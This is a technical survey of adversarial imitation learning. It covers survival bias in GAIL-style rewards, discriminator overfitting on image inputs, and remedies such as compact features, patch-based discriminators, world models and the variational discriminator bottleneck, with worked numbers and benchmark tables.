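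The requirement that good states lead to one another is harder to meet. In Breakout, a broken brick does not come back until the wall is cleared, so most screens can never follow most others. Training finds only an approximate match, and if that match is ε worse than the best possible one, the bound grows by 8ε/c, where c is the smallest probability of getting from any good state to any other at a later step. In the 20-state problem, ε/c was about 0.44, which adds 3.5 to the bound. In Breakout, c would be zero or close to it, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

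The theory also treats every state separately and assumes known transitions. A Breakout agent doesn't know the transitions, so it must estimate how often it visits each state by playing, which requires additional exploration. Almost none of the screens it sees appear in the demonstrations, so the discriminator has to learn which differences between screens matter. In Yu and colleagues' Atari experiments, GAIL did no better on Breakout than random play, although Xu and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence of the same success with few demonstrations.

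### Survival bias

When a wrong action ends the episode, an agent can also do well for a reason unrelated to the demonstrations. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and stops when the episode ends, so it favours long episodes. The alternative reward, log D, is always negative, so it favours short ones.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example in which the positive reward favours the wrong behaviour. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so the discriminator outputs 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The move back earns 0 because the expert never makes it. With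 a discount factor of 0.99, the route with the loop earns a total of 2.44 and the direct route earns 1.78, so this reward encourages the agent to keep looping.

When rewards are negative, a walking robot may learn to fall before it learns to imitate, because falling ends the episode. Suppose that D = 0.1 for all of the robot's moves early in training. With log D as the reward, the robot receives −2.30 per step. Ignoring discounting, a robot that falls after 20 steps receives a total of −46, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps receives about −2,300. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but here it is also negative, at −2.20 per step.

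*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* measured the positive bias by training a Hopper agent with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 everywhere. The agent earned the same positive reward at every step and received no information from the demonstrations, yet it scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning. The bias hurt performance on two robot-arm tasks that reward finishing quickly, where GAIL's reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations.

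Their remedy is to add an end state that continues after the episode is over, and to let the discriminator learn its reward. If the expert finishes early, the end state is common in the expert's data and gets a high reward, so the agent has no reason to delay finishing. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks. The experiment also suggests a useful control for games like Breakout, where staying alive is much of the task. Training one agent on a constant positive reward would show how much the demonstrations add.

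### A comparison of 500,000 agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested how much such design choices affect performance by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five tasks, a simulated robot walks or runs. In three others, a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations for these eight tasks. The last two tasks repeat two of the hand tasks with demonstrations from people. Each task had 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step.

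The first round varied 57 settings at random, and the main round varied 43 after removing poor options. For each option, Orsini and colleagues reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

Survival bias also appeared in tasks with episodes of varying length, where GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives until an explicit end state was added. With the end state, AIRL's reward worked best for demonstrations from trained agents, and GAIL's worked best for human demonstrations. Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Pretraining with behaviour cloning helped little, because the untrained discriminator soon spoiled the cloned policy.

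Methods that restrain the discriminator made little difference on the four easiest robots but helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often worked about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training.

Human demonstrations changed several conclusions. Discriminators needed more regularization and did better when their input left out the expert's actions. One likely reason is that the agent may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly, because people worked at their own speed and stopped when they chose, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. GAIL's reward corresponds to a divergence with a finite maximum, whereas the divergence behind AIRL's reward becomes infinite if the agent visits a state that the expert never visits. This may make AIRL's reward less suitable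 when an exact match is impossible. Only two tasks had human demonstrations, so this explanation is tentative.

The comparison contains no image-based tasks, and the researchers used the true reward, which an imitation learner normally lacks, to choose settings. It therefore shows what adversarial imitation can achieve with good tuning on compact inputs. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021), a separate comparison with automatic tuning, recommends considering non-adversarial methods, partly because adversarial training can be unstable.

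### Faster rates in theory

Recent theory has improved the guarantees for larger numbers of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing the bound tenfold took 100 times as many. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for the maximum-entropy form with rewards that are weighted sums of features, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole episodes, minus the divergence that would remain with the best reward in the class.

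If transitions are deterministic and the features can express the expert's reward, the error is of order d/n. This matches Foster and colleagues' rate for behaviour cloning, which requires a simple formula with d features for the expert's *policy* rather than the reward. The better method is therefore the one whose target, reward or policy, is easier to describe. In Breakout, the reward is easier to describe because it depends on broken bricks, while the correct move depends on where the ball will land. This favours inverse reinforcement learning, provided someone supplies the features and the algorithm can find the best policy for each candidate reward. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test whether these conditions hold in practice.

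Two other results concern adversarial imitation:

- Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a method that also learns a model of the environment. Their guarantees do not worsen with the horizon, and they become stronger as the environment approaches determinism.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a bound of order 1/K + 1/N for K practice episodes and N demonstrations. It applies to an imitation gap with added regularisation terms, so it does not directly limit the loss in true return.

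With a single recording, 1/N is 1, so neither rate explains success. Xu and colleagues' argument about bad states remains more informative in that case.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, a word or part of a word, so the transitions are known and deterministic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when transitions are deterministic, inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood have the same solutions if they choose among the same policies. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers is maximum likelihood, so for a given prompt, switching to the inverse reinforcement learning objective cannot by itself extract more from those answers. Any advantage in the ideal case has to come from restricting which rewards are possible.

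A fine-tuned model may still make mistakes when the text it generates drifts from the demonstrations. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to address this by inferring a reward for the reasoning process from experts' written reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a related method that needs only expert answers to questions and trains the model against a critic, much as GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator.

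*Escaping the Verifier* also cites a finding by Sun and van der Schaar (2025) that a classifier trained this way can effectively pick the best of several generated answers. This is an easier test than training a model on the classifier's scores, because a model trained on them can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

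## Discriminators that overfit to images, and compact features as a remedy

In adversarial imitation, the agent learns about the task mainly through the discriminator. When there are few demonstrations and the inputs are images, the discriminator can learn to recognise the recorded images instead of the behaviour they show, and its reward then gives the policy little guidance. Most remedies reduce what the discriminator has to learn, usually by replacing the image with a much smaller set of features.

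### How a discriminator memorises expert images

Suppose GAIL has one Breakout demonstration of 1,577 steps and collects 1,024 steps of the agent's play before each update. The failure can then develop as follows:

1. The discriminator trains on the same 1,577 expert images at every update, while the agent's images keep changing.
2. With so many pixels, countless rules separate the two sets perfectly. Even a weighted sum of d pixel values with a threshold can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 images, provided that no image is a weighted combination of the others. Here d + 1 is 28,225, and there are only 2,601 images.
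3. Many of these rules fit details of the recorded images, so they also reject new images from the same expert.
4. The discriminator gives all the agent's images a D close to 0, including those that show good play.
5. The rewards for good and bad play become almost equal, and the policy stops improving.

Breakout's images are more alike than step 2 assumes, because most pixels rarely change. But a convolutional network, the usual choice for images, can represent far more rules than a weighted sum. If the discriminator received only the five numbers needed to keep the ball in play, the same guarantee would cover just six examples.

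A useful discriminator might output 0.6 for a good screen and 0.3 for a bad one, which gives GAIL rewards of 0.92 and 0.36. An overfitted one might output 0.01 and 0.001, which gives rewards of 0.010 and 0.001, and chance differences between episodes easily hide so small a gap. AIRL's rewards for the same two outputs are −4.60 and −6.91, so the gap remains large. However, an overfitted discriminator may be ranking the screens by their resemblance to particular recorded images, so a large difference in reward is not necessarily useful.

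The divergence that GAIL minimises has the same weakness. If the agent never reproduces an expert image exactly, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of images is at its maximum however well the agent plays. GAIL avoids this only if its discriminator generalises.

### The reward changes while the policy learns

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, but each discriminator update changes the reward. Algorithms such as TRPO and PPO evaluate an action by comparing its results with an estimate of the state's usual value. Tucker and colleagues point out that this estimate is based on earlier versions of the reward, which may differ substantially from the current one.

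For example, if D is 0.5 for all the agent's moves, GAIL's reward is 0.69 per step, and a long episode has a discounted return of about 69 at γ = 0.99. If an update lowers D to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.105 and the same episode's return drops to 10.5. Until the value estimate adjusts, even a good action seems bad because its return is far below 69.

Tucker and colleagues reduce the problem by shifting and rescaling the rewards to keep their mean and standard deviation constant. They compute both from the trajectories used in the discriminator's last update, so the policy can still earn above-average rewards until the next one. They argue that adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the best policy. But for adding a constant, this is true only when all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, normalisation can introduce survival bias.

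### A first attempt at video games

In 2018, Tucker and colleagues tried to make AIRL work on games. Their baseline replaced its networks with convolutional ones and trained the policy with PPO. The demonstrations were eight trajectories from an agent trained on the true reward. They then made three changes:

- **More background samples.** The original AIRL trains the discriminator on the agent's latest rollout, here only 1,024 steps. The new version uses the last several rollouts.
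- **Reward normalisation**, as described above.
- **An autoencoder for the discriminator's input.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The discriminator receives the code, while the policy still receives the image.

The autoencoder trains without demonstrations, using frames from random play that are easy to collect, so the scarce expert data is needed only to train the discriminator to recognize good codes. But random play may never reach important parts of the game.

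Ordinary autoencoders often left the ball or paddle out of their reconstructions. A ball that covers four of a frame's 7,056 pixels takes up only 0.06% of the image, so omitting it barely increases the average reconstruction error. Tucker and colleagues used the fact that simple games display only a few colours. Their network predicts the probability that each pixel belongs to each of several classes, which each have a typical brightness. On Pong, the average error was about the same as for a conventional autoencoder, but the ball was much sharper.

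One of the two test games was Catcher, in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The best versions of the method performed nearly as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the extra background samples, and the autoencoder made no difference, perhaps because the images are simple. Results varied widely between runs.

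Enduro is an Atari racing game in which the background and the cars change colour over time. The baseline scored zero, the same as random play. With more background samples, the agents scored some points, with or without the autoencoder, but far fewer than the expert, which scored over 400. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

Tucker and colleagues also tested directly for overfitting by giving the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert and measuring how often it attributed them to the agent. A rate above 50% is a sign of overfitting, because the discriminator then recognises the particular recordings but not the expert. Using more background samples greatly lowered the rate in both games. On Enduro, the autoencoder also helped, giving a lower rate with 1,024 frames of training data than raw images did with more than 16,000.

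However, the number of background samples affected the agents' scores more than the autoencoder did. Reducing overfitting on expert images is therefore not enough to make a reward useful. The extra samples may have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the discriminator compare the expert with a wider range of poor play.

### HashReward: training the code with expert and agent labels

An autoencoder preserves whatever helps reconstruct the image, which may not be what distinguishes good play from bad. In *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward*, Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021) therefore train the code and the discriminator together.

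They describe a trade-off in how strong the discriminator should be. It must be strong enough to give low rewards to behaviour unlike the expert's, but if it is too strong, it also gives low rewards to behaviour close to the expert's. Compressing the images limits the discriminator's strength, but too much compression removes the information it needs.

A generalisation bound expresses this trade-off. Let φ be the function that turns trajectories into features, m the number of demonstrations and X the demonstrations themselves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories is at most

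Δ₁ + Δ₂ + 6Δ·√(log(2/δ) / 2m) + (24·‖φ(X)‖·R / m)·(1 + log(m / (3·‖φ(X)‖·R))) + η

The terms have the following meanings:

- Δ₁ is the change in the measured distance that results from comparing features instead of images.
- Δ₂ is the error from imperfect training of the discriminator.
- Δ is the largest output the discriminator can produce, in absolute value.
- ‖φ(X)‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared feature values in the demonstrations.
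- R measures the complexity of the discriminator network.
- η is the distance that remains, according to the trained discriminator, when policy training ends.

A short code reduces ‖φ(X)‖. A stack of four frames with every pixel at half brightness (0.5) has a norm of 84, while a code of 64 values that are all 1 or −1 has a norm of 8. But a code that discards important differences increases Δ₁, so the best features have a small norm and still distinguish the expert from the agent.

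The bound explains the design but is too loose to predict performance. With 20 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the third term alone is 1.82Δ, close to the distance's maximum possible value of 2Δ. The theorem also assumes that φ is invertible, which is impossible for a hash code because a 64-bit code has only 2^64 possible values, whereas four frames with 256 shades of grey have 2^225,792. The proof does not seem to use this assumption, since any lost information would increase Δ₁. But the theorem places no limit on Δ₁, so it cannot guarantee that a particular code keeps enough information.

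HashReward's code consists of l numbers close to 1 or −1. Its training loss compares two images at a time, s_i and s_j, with codes b_i and b_j, and adds up four parts:

1. **Reconstruction:** the squared difference between each image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
2. **Binary values:** λ times the squared distance of the code's absolute values from 1, with λ = 0.01.
3. **Same source:** ½‖b_i − b_j‖² if both images come from the expert or both from the agent, which pulls their codes together.
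4. **Different sources:** ½·max(2l − ‖b_i − b_j‖², 0) if one comes from each, which pushes their codes apart.

Two binary codes that differ in k places have a squared distance of 4k, so the fourth part becomes zero when they differ in half their places, which is 32 places for a 64-bit code. The usual discriminator loss is added to these parts and also adjusts the code.

The third part probably helps stop the discriminator from separating the agent's codes from the expert's too well, even though the fourth part pushes them apart. It gives all expert images similar codes, so the code cannot rely on the peculiarities of individual images. When the agent starts to reach screens like the expert's, the third and fourth parts conflict, and the two sets of codes begin to overlap.

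#### Results on Atari

Cai and colleagues tested HashReward on 15 Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories per game. Each method trained for 10 million steps in three runs. They trained the autoencoder in advance on 40 million frames from the demonstrations and random play. The table shows average scores for five of the games. "GAIL with autoencoder" uses only the reconstruction part of the loss, and "HashReward, no binary part" omits the second part.

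| Game | GAIL | GAIL with autoencoder | HashReward, no binary part | HashReward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 26.8 | 26.1 | −0.7 | 84.7 | 95.7 |
| Qbert | 3,634 | 1,126 | 4,001 | 4,554 | 4,750 |
| Pong | −18.4 | −14.6 | −18.0 | −5.3 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 10.5 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.7 | 144.4 |
| Enduro | 26.5 | 70.0 | 209.1 | 219.9 | 469.9 |

HashReward scored highest among the imitation methods on 12 of the 15 games, and the curiosity-based method of Yu and colleagues scored highest on two of the others. HashReward came close to the expert's score on Boxing and Qbert but reached less than half of it on Breakout and Enduro. On Pong, it reproduced one of the expert's hardest shots, hitting the ball with the short edge of the paddle, but lost on average.

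The autoencoder alone beat plain GAIL on only six of the 15 games, so compressing the image is not a reliable remedy by itself. Unsupervised hashing, which uses the first two parts of the loss, beat GAIL on only three. With the labels but without the binary part, the method beat GAIL on ten. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training the code to separate expert from agent, although the binary part also mattered a great deal in Boxing.

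Cai and colleagues scaled every method's reward to lie between 0 and 1 and did not include an agent with a constant reward, so it is unknown how much of each score comes from survival bias. Boxing is stronger evidence than Breakout in this respect, because a match lasts a fixed time unless someone lands 100 punches.

The test was also repeated on five simulated robots, with the discriminator given a single camera frame and the policy given the usual physical measurements. HashReward almost matched the expert on Hopper, scoring 2,217 against 2,305. On HalfCheetah, it scored higher than any other method, but still only −79 against the expert's 1,189. A single frame does not show speed, which may explain why the robot did not learn to run from the discriminator's feedback.

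#### What the learned reward looked like on Qbert

Cai and colleagues plotted the learned reward alongside the true score during training on Qbert. With GAIL, the learned reward for the agent's play stayed low even as the true score rose. With unsupervised hashing, the learned rewards for the agent and the expert were almost the same throughout, so the discriminator could not separate good play from bad. HashReward's learned reward rose with the true score. Its codes for the agent's play also moved closer to the expert's, from clearly different after one million steps to similar after ten million.

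These curves support the trade-off, but a flat learned reward does not prove the discriminator is useless. The discriminator keeps training as the agent improves, so its average output can stay low while it still ranks better actions above worse ones. GAIL's final score on Qbert was 77% of the expert's, which would be hard to explain if its reward contained no useful information.

### Judging small parts of the image

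*Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces PatchAIL, which simplifies the discriminator's task without compressing the image. PatchAIL divides the image into overlapping patches and scores each one separately. In its standard form, the discriminator outputs a grid of 39 × 39 probabilities, each based on a region of 22 × 22 pixels. The agent's reward is the average of log D − log(1 − D) over the grid.

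Each image now provides 1,521 labelled patches instead of one labelled example, although the patches overlap heavily. Each patch covers only 7% of an 84 × 84 image, so the discriminator can no longer learn a rule that depends on the exact arrangement of the whole screen. A small unusual detail also affects only some of the patches, whereas it could make a whole-image discriminator reject everything. The method has a drawback in games like Breakout, where the correct move depends on the distance between the ball and the paddle, because no single patch contains both when they are far apart.

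Liu and colleagues compared PatchAIL with two alternatives on seven simulated control tasks, using ten demonstrations without actions and five runs. One alternative was a discriminator that judges the whole image. The other used features from the network that estimates the agent's future reward, so early in training the features and the reward depend on each other.

| Task | Whole image, 500,000 steps | Whole image, 1 million | Shared features, 1 million | PatchAIL, 1 million | Expert |
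|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 547 | 110 | 826 | 875 | 976 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 693 | 367 | 844 | 854 | 859 |
| Cheetah Run | 335 | 791 | 646 | 654 | 890 |
| Hopper Stand | 729 | 762 | 676 | 781 | 939 |
| Quadruped Run | 265 | 354 | 331 | 406 | 547 |

With the whole-image discriminator, the agent often came close to the expert's performance before collapsing, as on Finger Spin. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but the same discriminator was also the best method on Cheetah Run. Liu and colleagues report that PatchAIL improved on the whole-image discriminator by an average of 131% after one million steps, a figure that matches a version of PatchAIL with an added bonus for resembling the expert's pattern of patches. Most of that average comes from the collapse on Finger Spin, and without that task it falls to 26%. PatchAIL's advantage over shared features was 11%.

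Patch size also matters. Judging each pixel separately did not produce a good policy, because a single pixel contains almost no information about behaviour. Regions of 50 × 50 pixels sped up early learning but made training extremely unstable. PatchAIL also learned faster than the alternatives on four Atari games, with 20 demonstrations per game.

Judging patches requires more computation. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) found that PatchAIL nearly doubled GAIL's training time and memory use on Cartpole Swingup. The paper proposes a discriminator that uses features learned by contrasting images with one another. This method learned more than PatchAIL in the same training time. Plain GAIL performed poorly in that comparison, even on Cartpole Swingup, the simplest task.

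### Learning a model of the environment

Compact features can also come from learning how the environment works. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, introduced V-MAIL, which trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The world model has three parts:

- An encoder combines the current image with the previous code and action into a new code z.
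- A transition model predicts the next code from the current code and action.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the code.

Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises differences between the encoder's code and the transition model's prediction. The code therefore has to contain the information needed to predict the future, including speeds. The world model trains on all the agent's experience as well as the demonstrations, so it has far more data than the discriminator. The discriminator then takes only the codes and actions as input.

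The world model also helps V-MAIL handle a reward that changes with each discriminator update, because V-MAIL can easily generate new practice inside the model after every update. Since the model, policy and discriminator are all neural networks, V-MAIL can also directly calculate how a change in the policy would affect the learned reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the code contains everything the history reveals about the state, the agent and expert diverge at least as much in their codes as in their images. An agent that matches the expert's codes therefore also matches its images. The theorem does not show that a discriminator is less likely to overfit to codes. Any such advantage has to come from the codes' smaller size and the larger dataset they are learned from.

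Errors in the model weaken this guarantee. Suppose the model's predicted distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most α in total variation, a distance between 0 and 1. The bound on the imitation gap then grows by at most αR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, this increase can reach 10R_max when α = 0.001, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, and the full largest possible return when α = 0.01.

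V-MAIL was tested on five image-based tasks with ten demonstrations each. *(Two earlier methods, Discriminator-Actor-Critic and a non-adversarial one, provided the comparison.)*

On the two locomotion tasks, the earlier methods at first learned faster than V-MAIL, but they were unstable and their results varied widely between runs. Rafailov and colleagues tried to stabilise Discriminator-Actor-Critic by constraining the discriminator, changing the batch sizes and giving the discriminator its own image encoder, but none of these changes fully prevented the decline in performance. V-MAIL solved both tasks reliably. It also came close to the expert in a car-racing game after about 200,000 steps, and learned to turn a valve with a robot claw in under 100,000 steps. It made some progress on the hardest task, rotating two balls in a robot hand, where the other methods made none.

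With a single demonstration, V-MAIL did almost as well as with ten on Cheetah Run but fell short of the expert on Walker Walk. Another version used the world model only for its features and trained the policy in the real environment. Its training was more stable than with raw pixels, but it was 30% less sample-efficient than the full V-MAIL. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from compact features and partly from training the policy inside the model.

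V-MAIL can also reuse its model for new tasks. After learning from related tasks, it received ten demonstrations of a new one and trained entirely inside the model. It reached 92.7% of the expert's return on Walker Walk and 97.9% on a claw task, compared with 26.8% and 8.3% for behaviour cloning. Rafailov and colleagues caution that a small code may not be able to represent cluttered scenes or deformable objects.

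A full world model may be unnecessary on simpler tasks. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) compares V-MAIL with LAIL, which also gives the discriminator compact features but does not learn to predict the environment.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | V-MAIL | LAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 971 | 939 | 962 | 980 |
| Finger Spin | 542 | 476 | 775 | 932 |
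| Cartpole Swingup | 329 | 512 | 873 | 881 |

LAIL took between 13% and 31% of V-MAIL's computing time to reach three quarters of the expert's performance. The Finger Spin scores varied too much between runs to separate the methods clearly, and behaviour cloning was already enough for Cup Catch.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the strongest recent results from images combine a latent discriminator with a policy that can already do part of the task. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start with a diffusion policy, a type of cloned policy that generates a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. Their method, SAILOR, then learns a world model and a discriminator on its codes. At each step, it works as follows:

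1. The cloned policy proposes eight actions.
2. SAILOR samples many small corrections to this plan and simulates each corrected plan in the world model.
3. The discriminator scores the predicted codes by how expert-like they are, and another network estimates the value of what comes afterwards.
4. SAILOR shifts its sampling towards the better corrections and repeats the search.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, and the process starts again.

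From time to time, SAILOR trains the cloned policy on the corrected actions, so later searches start from a better plan.

Across 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policies five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. But SAILOR also practises in the environment, unlike the diffusion policies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compact features. Jain and colleagues found that SAILOR needed much less practice than methods that update a diffusion policy directly with a learned reward, which suggests that the world model and the search help beyond the practice itself.

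Latent codes do not always prevent overfitting. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, tested IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that uses a world model, and found that its discriminator became too powerful on several tasks, even with a *gradient penalty*, which discourages abrupt changes in the discriminator's output. IQ-MPC succeeded in 12% to 79% of attempts on six manipulation tasks with physical measurements as inputs and 100 demonstrations each. Their method, which replaces the discriminator with an estimate of how common each code is in the expert's and the agent's data, succeeded in 81% to 99%.

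On three tasks with image inputs, their method outperformed IQ-MPC on two and roughly matched it on the third. In one of IQ-MPC's failures, on Cheetah Run, the discriminator became too powerful when the expert had learned from physical measurements and the researchers rendered its recordings as images. IQ-MPC performed well on this task when the expert had learned from images. The first expert may have relied on details that are hard to see, which would make its behaviour harder for an image-based agent to copy.

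Features can also come from a network trained on other images. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) uses a discriminator's output as a reward to improve an image generator. Discriminators built on frozen features from large pretrained vision networks worked well, while one trained from scratch did worst. Six different pretrained networks all led to similar improvements. This is encouraging for imitation learning, but controlling an agent is a different task from generating images, and features that capture the overall content of a photograph may not record the exact position of a four-pixel ball.

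Pretraining can help the reward as well as the features. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when adversarial imitation starts from a cloned policy, errors in the reward become the main source of the remaining imitation gap. This fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that an untrained discriminator soon spoils a cloned policy. Pretraining both the policy and the reward gives a better bound than standard adversarial imitation, and it improved results in experiments.

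A discriminator that avoids overfitting may still provide a poor reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated table game in which players move a peg to strike a ball. Its discriminator correctly distinguished demonstrations from the agent's behavior only 55–60% of the time, and its score sensibly fell as the peg moved away from the ball. The agent still played poorly. The discriminator judged only one moment at a time, and a peg can be near the ball without hitting it well. *TAD* (2026), which applies a GAIL-style reward to robot policies that follow written instructions, also distinguishes a discriminator's accuracy from success at the task.

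## Limiting the information that reaches the discriminator

An alternative to compact features is to keep the full input but limit how much information about it the discriminator can use. Peng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as the *variational discriminator bottleneck*. It addresses a problem that can persist even with unlimited demonstrations, because a discriminator can sometimes perfectly separate expert behavior from the agent's without overfitting.

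### Why a perfect discriminator gives little guidance

In a GAN, the generator learns from gradients that show how to change an image slightly to increase the discriminator's output. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why these gradients vanish when the discriminator becomes too good.

Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so real images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. The generator's images also fill only a thin surface. Two such surfaces usually miss each other or meet only in an even thinner set, just as two curves on a sheet of paper cross at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists, with D = 1 on real images and D = 0 on generated ones. This discriminator is also flat around almost every image, so a small change to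 a generated image leaves D at 0 and the gradient is zero.

A trained discriminator only approximates this perfect one. If its values and slopes differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε in total, the generator's gradient is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), so it vanishes as the discriminator improves. Here M measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images looked very good.

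A common fix is to train the generator to minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D), because −log D has a much steeper slope when D is near 0. But the steeper slope also magnifies the discriminator's errors. If those errors behave like random noise, the generator's updates have infinite variance.

A GAIL policy learns from rewards instead of these gradients, but a flat discriminator still harms it by giving similar states almost the same reward. Using the gradient as well may not help. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) added the gradient of the immediate reward to the usual policy gradient, which accounts for later rewards, but only when the two pointed in similar directions. This almost never happened, and performance did not improve.

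The theorem applies less strictly to imitation than to image generation. The agent and the expert act in the same environment, so they can reach exactly the same states. But early in training, when the agent still plays badly, the states they visit may overlap very little.

### Why fixed noise is a fragile cure

Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which blurs the two sets of images until they overlap. Choosing how much noise to add is difficult.

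Suppose the expert's data consists of one Breakout screen and the agent's of another. Let d be the distance between them, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If each pixel receives normal noise with standard deviation σ, the best discriminator's output for the agent's original screen is

D = 1 / (1 + exp(d² / 2σ²))

If the screens differ by a row of bricks that changes 400 pixels by half their brightness range, d is 10. If they differ only in the position of a four-pixel ball, eight pixels change by the full range and d is about 2.8. With σ = 1, D is 0.018 for the misplaced ball but about 2 × 10⁻²² for the missing bricks, so any screen with different bricks gets almost no reward. Noise strong enough to blur the bricks also hides the ball's position. Raising σ to 10 increases D for the bricks to 0.38, but D for the ball is then 0.49, almost the same as for a perfect match.

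The right amount of noise also changes as the agent's behaviour approaches the expert's. Peng and colleagues therefore add the noise to a learned code instead of the pixels, and adjust its effect during training.

### How the bottleneck works

The discriminator has two parts. An *encoder* turns each input x into a random code z. For each number in the code, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², then draws a value from the corresponding normal distribution. A simple classifier then estimates from z whether the input came from the expert.

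The bottleneck limits the *mutual information* between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input:

I(X, Z) = E_x[KL(E(z | x) ‖ p(z))]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E(z | x) is the distribution of codes for one input, and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs. If every input has the same code distribution, the code carries no information about the input, and I(X, Z) is zero.

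Calculating p(z) is difficult because it requires averaging over all inputs. Peng and colleagues replace it with a standard normal distribution r(z), which gives an upper bound:

E_x[KL(E(z | x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X, Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(X, Z)

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Keeping the left-hand side below a limit I_c therefore keeps the mutual information below I_c too. For a single input, the divergence has a simple formula:

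KL = ½ · Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

A number with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to this sum. Moving the mean away from 0 or reducing the noise increases it, so the encoder has to limit the differences it preserves.

Training minimises the usual discriminator loss plus β times the amount by which the average KL exceeds I_c. After each update, β changes as follows:

β ← max(0, β + α·(average KL − I_c))

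The average covers equal numbers of expert and agent inputs, and α is a small step size, 0.00001 in the imitation experiments. β rises, strengthening the penalty, when the codes carry more information than the limit allows, and falls when they carry less.

Unlike pixel noise, this constraint does not depend on how many pixels a feature covers. The encoder could represent the gap between ball and paddle as one large number and leave out the bricks, but the constraint does not guarantee that it will.

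### How I_c limits accuracy

When half the inputs come from the expert, identifying the source of each one perfectly requires one bit of information, or log 2 = 0.69 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. The code cannot reveal more about the source than about the whole input. Fano's inequality therefore sets a minimum for the discriminator's error rate p (for p up to one half):

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ≥ log 2 − I_c

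With I_c = 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the discriminator's error rate p is at least 4.8%, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 95%. With I_c = 0.2 nats, the maximum accuracy is about 80%.

Peng and colleagues write that any information limit I_c below 1 prevents perfect classification, since the task requires one bit. But their KL formula uses natural logarithms, so the threshold is 0.69, and a limit of 0.8 would not rule out a perfect discriminator. This does not affect their imitation experiments, which used limits of 0.5 or less.

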